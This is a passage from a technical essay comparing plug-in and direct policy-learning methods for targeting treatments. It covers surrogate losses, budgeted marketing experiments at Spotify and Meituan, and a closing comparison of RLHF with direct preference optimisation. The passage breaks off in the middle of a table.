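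For hinge loss, C(a, η) = 1 + (1 − 2η)a when a is between −1 and 1. If η is above one half, the best treated score is 1, with a loss of 2 − 2η, and the best untreated score is just below 0, with a loss of 1. If η is below one half, the best treated score is 0, with a loss of 1, and the best untreated score is −1, with a loss of 2η. In both cases, the treated loss minus the untreated loss is 1 − 2η. Hinge loss is the only common convex loss with this gap. For quadratic loss the gap has size (1 − 2η)², and for exponential loss it has size 1 − 2√(η(1 − η)).

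A three-group example of the kind Kitagawa and colleagues use shows what can go wrong. Suppose a firm groups people by how long they have been customers, and has promised never to give a coupon to newer customers while refusing it to longer-standing ones.

| | Group 0 (newest) | Group 1 | Group 2 (oldest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total weight | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| η | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Hinge gap | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
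| Exponential gap | −0.286 | 0.083 | −0.2 |

Without the promise, the firm would treat groups 0 and 2. The promise limits the firm to four rules, and the next table gives the lowest loss possible under each.

| Groups treated | 0-1 loss | Hinge loss | Exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | 0.760 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.700 | 0.930 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.695 | 0.940 | 0.980 |
| All | 0.485 | 0.730 | 0.894 |

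The best allowed rule treats only the oldest customers. Hinge loss ranks the four rules correctly because its value for each rule is exactly 0.245 above the 0-1 loss. Exponential loss is lowest for the rule that treats everyone. If the average of |φ| is 10, choosing that rule costs the firm 10 × (0.485 − 0.455) = 0.3 per customer.

The firm can treat group 0 only if it also treats group 1, so its choice depends on the relative importance of mistakes about the two groups. Per unit of weight, a mistake about group 0 should count 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as much as a mistake about group 1. It counts 3.4 times as much under exponential loss and about 3.1 times as much under quadratic loss. Curved losses exaggerate the importance of groups for which the right treatment is clear. Squared error similarly favoured fitting the group with an effect of 10 over the group with an effect of 1. Without restrictions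 on the rules, this does no harm because the analyst can choose each group's treatment separately.

With hinge loss, the firm's regret relative to the best allowed rule is still at most the amount by which its score's hinge loss exceeds the minimum among allowed scores, even if the best policy overall is not allowed. So a score that comes close to that minimum gives a rule nearly as good as the best allowed one.

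### When the score must have a simple form too

This guarantee is less useful in practice because the set of allowed scores is not convex, which makes it hard to search even when the loss is convex. For example, the firm's promise allows the scores (1, 0.1, 0.1), which treat everyone, and (−0.1, −1, 0.1), which treat only the oldest customers. Their average, (0.45, −0.45, 0.1), breaks the promise because it treats groups 0 and 2 but not group 1.

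To make the problem convex, the analyst has to restrict the scores themselves, and then even hinge loss can fail. Suppose the scores in the last example must lie on a non-decreasing straight line, so that f(1) is midway between f(0) and f(2). The hinge loss becomes

1 − 0.21f(0) + 0.24f(1) − 0.06f(2) = 1 − 0.09f(0) + 0.06f(2).

Since f(0) cannot exceed f(2), the lowest value is 0.97, when every score is 1. The firm therefore treats everyone, although a line that is positive only for group 2 would give a better rule. To compare that rule fairly using hinge loss, its scores would have to be (−1, −1, 1), and no straight line gives those three scores. Lines can produce all four allowed rules, but not all the scores needed for a fair comparison.

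Kitagawa and colleagues give two conditions under which hinge loss still finds the best allowed rule:

1. Whatever cut-off the analyst applies to an allowed score, the customers above it form an allowed set.
2. For every allowed rule, the class contains the score that is 1 for the customers it treats and −1 for everyone else.

Lines meet only the first condition, while the class of all non-decreasing scores meets both. In the example, this class includes the scores (−1, −1, 1), whose hinge loss of 0.91 is lower than that of any line.

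The conditions work because any score between −1 and 1 is an average of steps. Each cut-off t in that range defines a step, which gives a customer 1 if the score is at least t and −1 if it is below. The average of the steps over all cut-offs is the original score. Hinge loss is linear in this range, so the score's hinge loss is the average of the steps' hinge losses. Each step's hinge loss is twice its 0-1 loss. Every step is an allowed rule under the first condition, so no score can have a hinge loss below twice the 0-1 loss of the best allowed rule. The second condition ensures that the class contains a score that attains this minimum.

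Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one requires an exact minimiser. Kitagawa and colleagues show why with two equally weighted groups. Everyone in the first should be treated and nobody in the second, but the rule may not treat the first without the second. Treating both or neither gives a 0-1 loss of one half. The scores −0.01 and 0.01 have a hinge loss of 1.01, just above the minimum of 1, yet thresholding them at zero treats only the second group and is wrong about everybody. A firm can protect itself by trying other cut-offs and keeping the one with the highest estimated value. The average 0-1 loss over all cut-offs is half the hinge loss, so at least one cut-off has a loss no higher than that. In this example, almost any cut-off other than zero gives a loss of one half.

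With non-decreasing scores, minimising hinge loss is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. The analyst gives each customer a score between −1 and 1 and requires that nobody score below a customer whose features are all equal or lower. This avoids the mixed-integer search that direct policy learning would need and finds the rule with the highest estimated value among all rules that respect the ordering. However, this class of rules is large, so learning a good one takes more data. The guaranteed convergence rate is n^(−1/2) for one feature but only n^(−1/d) for three or more, where n is the sample size and d is the number of features.

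Kitagawa and colleagues applied the method to 9,223 applicants to an American job-training programme, using a rule that gave priority to people with less education and lower earnings. They learned the rule on about three quarters of the data and evaluated it on the rest. The rule offered training to 78 per cent of people and raised net earnings over 30 months by an estimated $626 per person (95 per cent interval −$618 to $1,869), compared with $67 (−$1,425 to $1,559) for offering training to everyone. Both intervals include zero, so the data do not establish that either policy beats offering no training.

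### Moving the cut-off

A simpler remedy is to keep the fitted score and move the cut-off. In the opening example, applying any cut-off below −0.5 to the least-squares line means treating everyone.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, study a doctor who treats a patient aggressively if the estimated probability of illness exceeds a cut-off. With a correct model and unlimited data, the standard cut-off, which balances the harm of needless treatment against the benefit of treating the sick, gives zero regret whatever those harms and benefits are. A researcher can therefore publish the probabilities and let each doctor choose a cut-off. With a misspecified model, choosing the model and cut-off together can do better than choosing them separately.

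Dominitz and Manski judge each combination of cut-offs by its maximum regret, the largest regret over all the true probabilities the doctor considers possible. They simulated a feature with four values, 194,481 possible sets of true probabilities and 6,561 combinations. When the true probabilities could be anything, misspecified models did much worse than the correct one. When the doctor knew that risk never fell as the feature rose, well-chosen cut-offs often brought the misspecified models' maximum regret close to zero. Choosing cut-offs well therefore depends on knowing something about the true function that the model leaves out.

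They also found that a badly matched model and cut-off sometimes had lower regret with 40 observations than with unlimited data. The opening example shows how this can happen. Suppose sampling error gives the line's prediction for group 0 a normal distribution around −0.5 with a standard error of 1. The prediction is then positive about 31 per cent of the time, and in those cases the firm makes the right decision for that group. With more data, the standard error shrinks and this happens less often. If the decisions for the other groups are always right, the expected regret is 0.23 per customer, compared with 0.33 when the firm knows the best-fitting line exactly.

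Restricting the probability cut-off can do harm even when the model is right. Medical guidelines, for example, often use the same cut-off for everyone. Suppose two kinds of patient are equally common, and the right cut-offs are 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. A cut-off of 0.5 for both gives a maximum regret of 0.4, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. A doctor who ignored the probabilities, treated every patient of the first kind and monitored every patient of the second would have a maximum regret of 0.1.

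A firm with experimental data can choose the cut-off by estimated payoff instead of maximum regret. This is direct policy learning over a class with one parameter, so it is quick and needs relatively little data. But changing the cut-off does not change the order in which the score ranks customers. If the fitted line ranks a group that the coupon harms above a group that it helps, every cut-off gives the wrong decision for at least one of them.

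### Refitting where mistakes are costly

Lawless and Zhou (2022), in *A Note on Task-Aware Loss via Reweighing Prediction Loss by Decision-Regret*, propose a remedy that needs only ordinary regression software. The analyst fits a pilot model by least squares and calculates how much each past case would have lost by following it. A second fit then gives each case the weight

ν · (loss from following the pilot) + (1 − ν),

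where ν is between 0 and 1. Cases that the pilot got wrong count for more, and the second term keeps the others from dropping out altogether.

In the opening example, the pilot loses 1 on each customer in group 0 and nothing on the rest, so group 0 has a weight of 1 and the other groups have a weight of 1 − ν. The new prediction for group 0 turns positive once ν exceeds 3/8. With ν = 0.8, the line predicts 0.65, 4.46 and 8.27, and the firm treats everyone. Repeating the procedure would undo the improvement. Since the new line makes no mistakes, every group would get the same weight, and the next fit would produce the original line again.

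Lawless and Zhou tested the method on finding the cheapest route across a 5 × 5 grid. When a linear model was badly misspecified, one round of reweighting cut regret by 30 to 60 per cent, even with large training sets. Further rounds made almost no difference. The results were comparable with those of SPO+, the convex surrogate from the previous section, but the test gave reweighting an advantage because Lawless and Zhou stopped SPO+ after five minutes and reported the value of ν that did best out of sample. Reweighting made little difference to random forests, which are flexible enough to fit the true costs more closely. An unweighted forest generally did better than even the reweighted linear model, so a firm that is free to use a flexible model may not need reweighting.

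Lawless and Zhou also state that with unlimited data and a correct model, the weighted fit recovers the right prediction. That is true if the weights depend only on a customer's features, but theirs also depend on the outcome. In the first section's example, nine in ten customers lose the firm 1 if they get a coupon, and the tenth gains it 20. A correct pilot predicts the average gain of 1.1 and gives them all coupons. This turns out to be a mistake for the nine, who get a weight of 1, but not for the tenth, who gets a weight of 1 − ν. The weighted average is (1.1 − 2ν)/(1 − 0.1ν), which is negative for any ν above 0.55, so the reweighted fit wrongly withholds the coupons. Averaging the weights over customers with the same features would prevent this, but it requires another estimate.

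The method also needs to know the outcome every option would have had in each past case, which a firm that sends coupons never sees. The firm could use pseudo-outcomes in place of the missing effects, but their noise would affect both the weights and the values the model has to fit.

### Using one model to evaluate and another to decide

An analyst can restrict the final rule without restricting the models used to evaluate it. In the opening example, the analyst could estimate the effect separately for each group, which would give 1, 1 and 10, and then search for the linear rule with the highest payoff according to those estimates. The search would choose to treat everyone. Athey and Wager's method separates the rule from the evaluation models in the same way.

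*Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Hu, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) measured the benefit by simulating a firm that chooses routes and sees only the total cost of the route it took. The true costs were cubic functions of three features. Hu and colleagues compared the plug-in method with SPO+, which used scores from a separate evaluation model. They sometimes left two of the higher-order terms out of the model that determined the policy, the evaluation model, or both. The table shows average regret with 1,600 past trips, as a percentage of the cost of the best policy. The ranges cover four ways of constructing the scores.

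| Policy model | Evaluation model | Plug-in | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.35 | 0.16–0.32 |
| Misspecified | Correct | 8.34 | 0.54–1.05 |
| Correct | Misspecified | 0.35 | 6.36–7.47 |
| Misspecified | Misspecified | 8.34 | 6.46–7.41 |

(The plug-in method has no separate evaluation model, so its figures depend only on the policy model.)

Targeting the decision removed most of the regret when only the policy model was wrong, but little when the evaluation model was wrong, because SPO+ was then optimising a biased estimate of the cost. Doubly robust scores corrected some of that bias. Hu and colleagues recommend a flexible model for evaluation and a simpler one for the policy, which makes the search easier.

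A policy class that excludes the best policy also slows learning. If the class contains the best policy, direct policy learning can approach it faster than 1/√n under the margin condition, which requires that the choice be close for few customers. If the class excludes it, the guarantee includes the regret of the best allowed policy, which never shrinks, plus a term that generally shrinks only like 1/√n. The analyst may then have to choose between two rules that make large mistakes about different people. The total losses from those mistakes can be nearly equal, which makes the better rule hard to identify even when no individual customer is a close call.

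## What trials and marketing data show

The examples in the last section were built to make the methods disagree, so we need real data to see how often they disagree in practice, and by how much. Most of the evidence comes from companies that run large randomised experiments on their own customers. In those studies, methods that target the decision usually beat methods that fit an outcome or an effect, typically by 1 or 2 per cent of total orders or streams. The choice of plug-in method, and of the data used to fit it, can matter as much.

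### Scoring a policy on an old experiment

A firm can compare policies by scoring them all on one past experiment, using the inverse-propensity estimate described earlier, which is cheaper than trying each policy on a random group of customers. The analyst learns the policies on part of the data and scores them on the rest. She scores each policy using the customers who happened to get the treatment it recommends. Since these customers were not used to learn the policies, the score is unbiased. But if she scores fifty policies and reports only the best, its score will again be too high.

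Experiments of ordinary size are often too small to show which of two policies is better. Kitagawa and Tetenov applied their method to the National JTPA Study, an American job-training experiment. Suppose an analyst compares two policies on 2,300 people held back from such an experiment, and the estimated difference in earnings per person has a standard error of $400. For a $100 difference to equal two standard errors, the standard error would have to fall to $50, which would take 64 times as many people, or nearly 150,000.

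### Choosing playlists at Spotify

The music-streaming service Spotify has far more data. In *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and colleagues (2020) used an experiment with 770 million observations, in which the company chose at random among four algorithms for filling a playlist. It used its existing algorithm in 86.68 per cent of cases and each of three new ones in 4.44 per cent. The aim was to use each user's country, device platform, subscription, time since joining and choice of playlist to pick the algorithm that would lead them to stream the most songs.

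They compared three methods, all using decision trees. The first predicts streams under each algorithm and picks the algorithm with the highest prediction. The second predicts how much each new algorithm would add to streams, by regression on the transformed outcome. Both are plug-in methods. The third treats the choice as weighted classification, with the algorithms as classes and each observation weighted by its streams divided by the probability of being assigned its algorithm.

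Scoring the policies on held-out data gives each observation with a new algorithm a weight of 22.5 and each one with the existing algorithm a weight of 1.15. The third method chose a new algorithm in about 91 per cent of cases, so its choices matched only about 12 per cent of observations, though that is still about 90 million. Increases in streams are relative to giving everyone the existing algorithm.

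| Method | Squared error for outcomes | Squared error for effects | Increase in streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict outcomes | 0.057 | 46.287 | 2.88% |
| Predict effects | 0.111 | 46.276 | 2.78% |
| Predict the best action | 0.059 | 46.305 | 3.71% |

Each method did best on its own objective, which supports the prediction that the most accurate model need not make the best decisions. Fernández-Loría and colleagues stress that the third method's gain is more than 28 per cent larger than that of either other method, but its lead in total streams is 0.8 to 0.9 per cent. Personalising by any method mattered more than the choice of method, since giving everyone the algorithm that did best on average produced no significant increase.

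A gap remains even with this much data. The five features have at most 10,944 combinations, with about 70,000 observations each on average. If the analyst made a separate decision for each combination, all three methods would agree apart from sampling error. A tree with fewer branches has to group combinations together, and each method groups them differently. Theory predicts an advantage for targeting the decision under this kind of restriction. The results for smaller sets of features fit this explanation. With one to three features, the third method did no better than at least one of the other two methods, and its lead appeared as the number of features grew.

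Its lead was smaller with random forests, as expected with more flexible models. It was also smaller with linear models, although misspecification should have made it larger. The loss function may explain this, because the linear version minimised a weighted logistic loss, and such a surrogate can lose its guarantee when the class of scores is restricted.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Fernández-Loría and colleagues tuned each method on its own loss, so they didn't choose the outcome and effect trees by how many streams the resulting policy would produce. A firm with experimental data could choose them that way and still use the plug-in method, which might close part of the gap. The third method only approximated direct policy learning, because the software could not split trees by weighted misclassification. It used Gini impurity instead, a smoother measure of how mixed the classes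 in a branch are. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because they come from ten rounds of cross-validation with overlapping training data.

### How much the plug-in method matters

The Spotify study also used a weak method for predicting effects, regression on the transformed outcome. Hitsch and Misra (2018), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Optimal Targeting Policy Evaluation*, compared ways of deciding who should get a retailer's catalogue. They call a method direct if it fits the effect of the mailing, and indirect if it fits spending with and without the mailing and then subtracts, so both kinds are plug-in methods. The direct methods typically earned more, on held-out customers from the same campaign and on data from a year later. The exception was regression on the transformed outcome, which did worse than many indirect methods because variation in the level of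 spending obscured the effect of the catalogue. It also did worse than predicting outcomes in the Spotify study, where a better estimate of the effect might have narrowed the third method's lead.

Differences between models can be much larger than this. In *Optimal Price Targeting*, Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal used supermarket data to estimate the profits of personalised pricing policies. Estimated profits from machine-learning methods ranged from 30.7 per cent below to 14.9 per cent above those from giving everyone the same coupon. How well a model predicted purchases was almost unrelated to profit.

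In field experiments on nearly half a million customers, Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) found that unobserved differences between customers explained about two thirds of the variation in treatment effects. Whatever loss the analyst uses, a policy based only on recorded features can't exploit that part of the variation.

### What uplift curves measure

Uplift researchers often judge a model by a curve instead of the value of one policy. They sort held-out customers by score. For each top share q of the list, they multiply q by the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated customers in that share. This estimates the gain per customer from treating that share, and plotting it against q gives the uplift curve. The Qini curve is similar but adjusts differently for unequal numbers of treated and untreated customers. The area between either curve and the straight line for random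 targeting summarises the ranking in one number.

The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether zero is a good cut-off. For example, the four equally large groups from the first section have true net effects of 5, 0.5, −0.5 and −4. One model might add 10 to every effect, while another might get every sign right but rank some groups in the wrong order.

| Predicted effects | Gain from treating the top 1, 2, 3 and 4 groups | Regret with a cut-off of zero |
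|---|---|---|
| 15, 10.5, 9.5, 6 | 1.25, 1.375, 1.25, 0.25 | 1.125 |
| 0.5, 5, −4, −0.5 | 0.125, 1.375, 0.375, 0.25 | 0 |

The first model has the best possible curve, but a firm that thresholds it at zero treats everyone and forgoes most of the available gain. The second has a much smaller area under its curve but makes every decision correctly. Moving the cut-off to the peak of the curve would correct the first model's decisions, though the firm needs experimental data to find the peak.

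If the firm has the budget to treat only one group, the first model is ten times as good. The textbook chapter *Uplift Modeling and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* gives this kind of limit as a reason evaluation centres on ranking and policy value rather than squared error.

### From a threshold to a budget

When customers cost different amounts to treat, ranking them by effect is no longer right. Let τʳ(x) be the promotion's effect on revenue and τᶜ(x) its effect on costs. With a budget B, the firm chooses zᵢ = 1 (treat) or 0 (do not) for each customer to maximise

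Σᵢ zᵢτʳ(xᵢ) subject to Σᵢ zᵢτᶜ(xᵢ) ≤ B.

Choosing which customers to treat on a fixed budget is a knapsack problem, like filling a bag with the most valuable items it can carry. An almost optimal solution is to treat customers from highest to lowest τʳ/τᶜ, the extra revenue per unit of cost, until the budget runs out. Suppose there are 100 customers in each of three groups and the budget is 800.

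| Group | Extra revenue per customer | Extra cost per customer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Every group is worth treating, so a cut-off of zero on the net effect doesn't help the firm choose. If the firm ranks the groups by extra revenue, it spends the whole budget on group A and brings in 1,000. If it ranks them by the ratio, it can treat groups C and B for 500 and 37 customers from group A with the rest of the budget, which brings in 1,470.

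The rule can still be written as a threshold that selects people for treatment when τʳ(x) − λτᶜ(x) is positive, where λ is the return on the last unit of budget, here 1.25. Without a budget limit, λ is 1 and the rule is to treat everyone with a positive net effect. An estimate that exaggerates every revenue effect by half would distort that rule but would not change the ranking by τʳ(x)/τᶜ(x) used under a budget. But dividing one estimate by the other can greatly magnify errors when the estimated cost is close to zero.

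Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Heterogeneous Causal Learning for Resource Allocation Problems in Marketing*, avoid the division by fitting the ratio itself. For customers with features x, their loss for a score s amounts to

τᶜ(x) · log(1 + eˢ) − τʳ(x) · s.

Its slope is τᶜ(x)/(1 + e⁻ˢ) − τʳ(x), which is zero when 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) equals τʳ(x)/τᶜ(x). The minimising score therefore ranks customers by the right ratio if the analyst first rescales the data so that ratios lie between 0 and 1. The method replaces the unknown effects with differences between treated and untreated customers in an experiment. Although the title calls this direct learning, it is a plug-in method with a better-chosen target.

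When there are several levels of discount, the firm gives each customer the level with the highest revenue minus λ times cost, and adjusts λ until it spends exactly the budget. For this case, the 2022 method fits the extra revenue per unit of cost from moving up one level. It assumes that this return falls with each step, which is not always true of real promotions.

### Three generations of tests at Meituan

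Zhou, Li and colleagues developed their method at Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery platform. Two later papers from the company go further towards optimising the decision. In *Decision Focused Causal Learning for Direct Counterfactual Marketing Optimization*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to predict each shop's orders and costs at every discount. The training loss combines the prediction error with the estimated payoff of the discounts those predictions would lead to. They estimate that payoff from shops that happened to get the recommended discount in an experiment. Small changes in a prediction usually leave the chosen discount unchanged, so one version of the method replaces each choice with probabilities that vary smoothly, and another calculates how far a prediction must move to change the choice.

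In *Bi-Level Decision-Focused Causal Learning for Large-Scale Marketing Optimization*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) supplement experimental data with the company's ordinary sales records, which are plentiful but confounded. They train the prediction model mainly on these records, filling in the missing outcomes with estimates. A second network adjusts those estimates so that the resulting decisions do well in the experiment.

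Each paper reports a four-week online test with random groups of shops.

| Test | Shops | Measure | Gain over a plug-in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Li and colleagues | 310,000 | Orders added by discounts | 14.3% |
| Zhou, Huang and colleagues | 310,000 | All orders | 2.17% |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | 790,000 | All orders | 3.22% |

The first gain looks much larger because it is measured only on extra orders, beyond those of a group with no discounts. In the second test, the 2022 method raised total orders by 1.32 per cent over a plug-in method. The two figures would agree if discounts produced roughly a tenth of orders, but the tests used different campaigns and plug-in methods.

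In the 2024 test, the new method's weekly gains over the plug-in method ranged from 1.4 to 3.0 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for each group's orders was about ±0.3 per cent of the plug-in group's first-week total, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gains. The new method's lead over the 2022 method is less certain, because it averaged 0.85 per cent and disappeared in the last week.

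These intervals leave out other sources of error. The same shops appear every day, so a t-test that treats each day as an independent observation makes the intervals too narrow. A discount at one shop can also draw customers away from a shop in another group, which raises one group's total and lowers the other's without adding an order for the platform. Zhou, Huang and colleagues report each group's orders but not its spending, so readers can't confirm that the groups used the same budget.

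### Were the baselines equally good?

In the 2025 test, the new method learned from the sales records as well as the experiment, so its 3.22 per cent gain cannot be attributed solely to targeting the decision. The 2025 paper also introduced a variant of the 2024 method that learned only from experimental data, and this variant gained 1.80 per cent in the same test. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also scored the methods on held-out experimental data from two campaigns. The table shows the change in orders at given budgets, relative to a plug-in method that fits one model to all discounts.

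| Method | Data for learning | Cash discounts | Percentage discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in with causal forest | Experiment | −2.33% | −3.20% |
| 2022 method | Experiment | −0.28% | +0.59% |
| 2024 method, best version | Experiment | +1.51% | +1.10% |
| Plug-in with bias correction (AutoDebias) | Both | +1.75% | +0.66% |
| 2025 method, best online version | Both | +2.97% | +2.49% |

The causal forest, which averages many trees fitted to the treatment effect, trailed the simplest plug-in method by more than the 2024 method led it. For cash discounts, a plug-in method that used both kinds of data did slightly better than the 2024 method did with only the experimental data. So a firm may gain as much from more data or a better estimator as from changing the loss. But the 2025 method did much better than every plug-in method that used the same two kinds of data, which is better evidence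 for learning the decision directly.

The 2022 method's advantage also shrank in later tests. Zhou, Li and colleagues had reported large improvements for it, but in 2025 Zhou, Huang and colleagues found it slightly worse than the simplest plug-in method in one campaign and slightly better in the other. Both papers also used public data from the advertising company Criteo, treating website visits as the cost and purchases as the revenue. On these data, the 2022 method's lead in the 2025 paper was less than half the standard deviation between training runs. Zhou, Huang and colleagues copied the plug-in methods' Criteo results from the 2022 paper instead of retuning and rerunning those methods.

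The 2024 paper's comparison on Meituan's own data is fairer because the simplest plug-in method and the new method used the same neural network. The plug-in method had the lower prediction error (0.2625 against 0.2642), but the best version of the new method produced 2.85 per cent more orders at the same budgets. Slightly less accurate predictions also led to better decisions at Spotify.

### What outsiders can check

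Outsiders can do little to verify these results. Meituan divided all its order figures by a baseline to keep them confidential. Hao Zhou is an author of all three papers, so the later tests are not independent replications. Three of the Spotify study's five authors worked at Spotify. Companies also have more reason to publish a new method when it does better than the old one. The Criteo data are public, but a ranking by purchases per visit gives little evidence of how a real budget would perform.

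The weekly results in the 2025 paper imply an average gain of about 3.1 per cent for its best method, not the reported 3.22. The difference is too small to change the conclusion. The weekly figures for the other methods in the same test agree with the reported averages.

None of these studies tests the fast convergence rates that theory predicts for plug-in methods with a correct model. Testing them would require tracking regret as the sample grows, but regret is measured against the best policy, which nobody knows for real customers.

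Researchers are still looking for ways to combine the approaches. *Policy-Aligned Estimation of Conditional Average Treatment Effects* (Timoshenko and Waisman, 2025) proposes fitting effects to suit the firm's profit objective. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) describes a system that estimates effects, runs experiments and paces its spending during a campaign.

Firms also continue to deploy plug-in systems. *LCM-Promo* (2026) reports a one-month test at iFood, a food-delivery company, on lapsed users across Brazil. The two groups had the same budget and the same method of allocating promotions, and differed only in the model that predicted responses. The new model, based on a language model, let iFood increase its customer segments from about 50 to more than 1,000, and its promotion options from 10 sets to over a million combinations.

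## Reward models and direct preference optimisation as the same choice

Developers of language models choose between the two approaches when they train a model on comparisons, in which a person or another AI system picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The policy is the language model itself, which gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). The usual two-stage method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model. The best-known method without a reward model is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

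RLHF only partly resembles the plug-in method, and DPO only partly resembles direct policy learning. RLHF also searches for the policy with the highest fitted value, while DPO never estimates a policy's value. As with coupons, the two methods agree if the models are flexible enough and there is enough data. Otherwise, the better method depends on what the models can't represent.

### From comparisons to a policy

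Both methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a reward r(x, y) and assumes that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response wins 73 per cent of comparisons against one whose reward is lower by 1, and 88 per cent against one whose reward is lower by 2. These percentages depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change them.

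In the first stage of RLHF, the developer fits a reward model r̂ by maximum likelihood. This means minimising the sum over all comparisons of

−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost. In the second stage, the developer trains the policy to maximise

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation is over responses that π generates and π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it was before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. It is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference.

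If the policy can be any distribution over responses, this problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the objective can be rewritten as

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), with π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never above zero, so the best policy is π*. In short, π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

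DPO uses this formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward shows that any policy π is optimal for the reward β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), give or take a constant for each prompt. Putting this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry likelihood cancels the constants, and the loss for each comparison becomes

−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

A developer can minimise this loss by ordinary supervised training, whereas RLHF needs a second model in memory and has to generate new responses throughout its second stage.

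### A threshold with soft edges

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, 1 and 0, like sending a coupon or not sending it. Dividing one probability by the other in the solution above and taking logs gives

log[π(1)/π(0)] = log[π_ref(1)/π_ref(0)] + Δr/β,

where Δr = r(1) − r(0) corresponds to the treatment effect. If the reference policy is evenly split, then π(1) = σ(Δr/β), a smooth version of the rule "treat if the effect is positive". As β goes to zero, the curve steepens into a step, and the policy always chooses the response with the higher reward.

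The next table shows how often the policy chooses the better response when the reference policy chooses it 10 per cent of the time.

| Reward gap Δr | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 23% | 94% | 100% |
| 2 | 45% | 86% | over 99.9% | 100% |

The better response becomes the more likely one only if Δr exceeds β log 9, or about 2.2β. Δr has to outweigh the reference policy's bias towards the worse response, just as a coupon's effect has to exceed its cost.

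A hard threshold at zero uses only the sign of the estimate, while a soft threshold also depends on its size. Halving every fitted reward leaves the signs correct but has the same effect as doubling β. If the true reward gap is 2 and β is 0.5, the policy should choose the better response 86 per cent of the time, but halving the rewards reduces this to 45 per cent.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, study cases like the 15 per cent in the table, where the optimal policy still favours the worse response. They argue that DPO and RLHF then have different objectives, because DPO only rewards improvement over the reference policy. Their argument seems to treat one response in each pair as the fixed winner. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is 0.5 higher still loses 38 per cent of its comparisons, and when the data include both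 its wins and its losses, the DPO loss is lowest exactly at RLHF's solution. If the better response always won, DPO would keep raising its probability, but a reward model fitted to the same data would also keep widening the gap between the two scores. With either method, a developer who wants the better response to be the more likely one, whatever the reference policy favoured, needs a small enough β.

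### What each method maximises

A neural network can't represent every distribution over responses, so in the second stage of RLHF the developer looks for the policy within a class that has the highest fitted reward after the penalty. In the terms of the earlier sections, this is direct policy learning with outcome-model scores rather than just thresholding. It has the same weakness, since the estimated value of a policy is right only if the reward model is. Doubly robust methods correct a wrong outcome model using the observed profit from each customer. RLHF can't make the same correction because comparisons record only which response won, not a reward.

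DPO has no separate reward model, but it still fits a reward. It selects the policy whose implied reward best predicts which responses were preferred, and the loss does not measure how good that policy's own responses are. DPO is therefore closer to the plug-in method than its name suggests, except that the score and the policy share the same parameters.

DPO is also less constrained where data are missing. Its loss depends only on responses that appear in the comparisons, whereas RLHF's penalty covers everything the policy might generate. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that DPO drops one of RLHF's constraints, so its solutions include all of RLHF's and others.

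Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They point out that RLHF returns the best policy in the class for its fitted reward, and DPO does the same for its implied reward. The method with the better reward therefore generally gives the better policy.

Neither method fits its reward for this use. Shi and colleagues show that if the policy class can match any reward the model produces, training the reward model to improve the policy's value after the penalty means reducing the squared error in reward gaps, averaged over pairs of responses that the resulting policy generates. Maximum likelihood instead averages over the pairs in the data and measures errors in predicted win rates. If two responses are equally good and the model puts the gap at 2, it predicts a win rate of 88 per cent instead of 50. If the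 true gap is 4 and the model puts it at 6, it predicts 99.8 per cent instead of 98.2. The reward gap is off by 2 both times, but the error in the win rate is about 25 times smaller in the second case, so maximum likelihood does little to correct it.

### When the models cannot represent the truth

Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so any difference comes from the reward and policy classes. They judge policies by penalised value, the average true reward minus the KL penalty. If the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy, both methods find that policy. If only the reward class is too small, DPO still finds the optimal policy, while RLHF may not. If only the policy class is too small, RLHF finds the best policy in the class, while DPO may not. If both are too small, either method can find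 the better policy.

One of their examples covers most of these cases. A prompt has three responses with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. A restricted reward class requires the third response's reward to be the average of the other two, and a restricted policy class requires the same for log-probabilities. With β = 0.1, the penalised values are as follows.

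| What is restricted | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither class | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Rewards | 0.67 | 0.96 |
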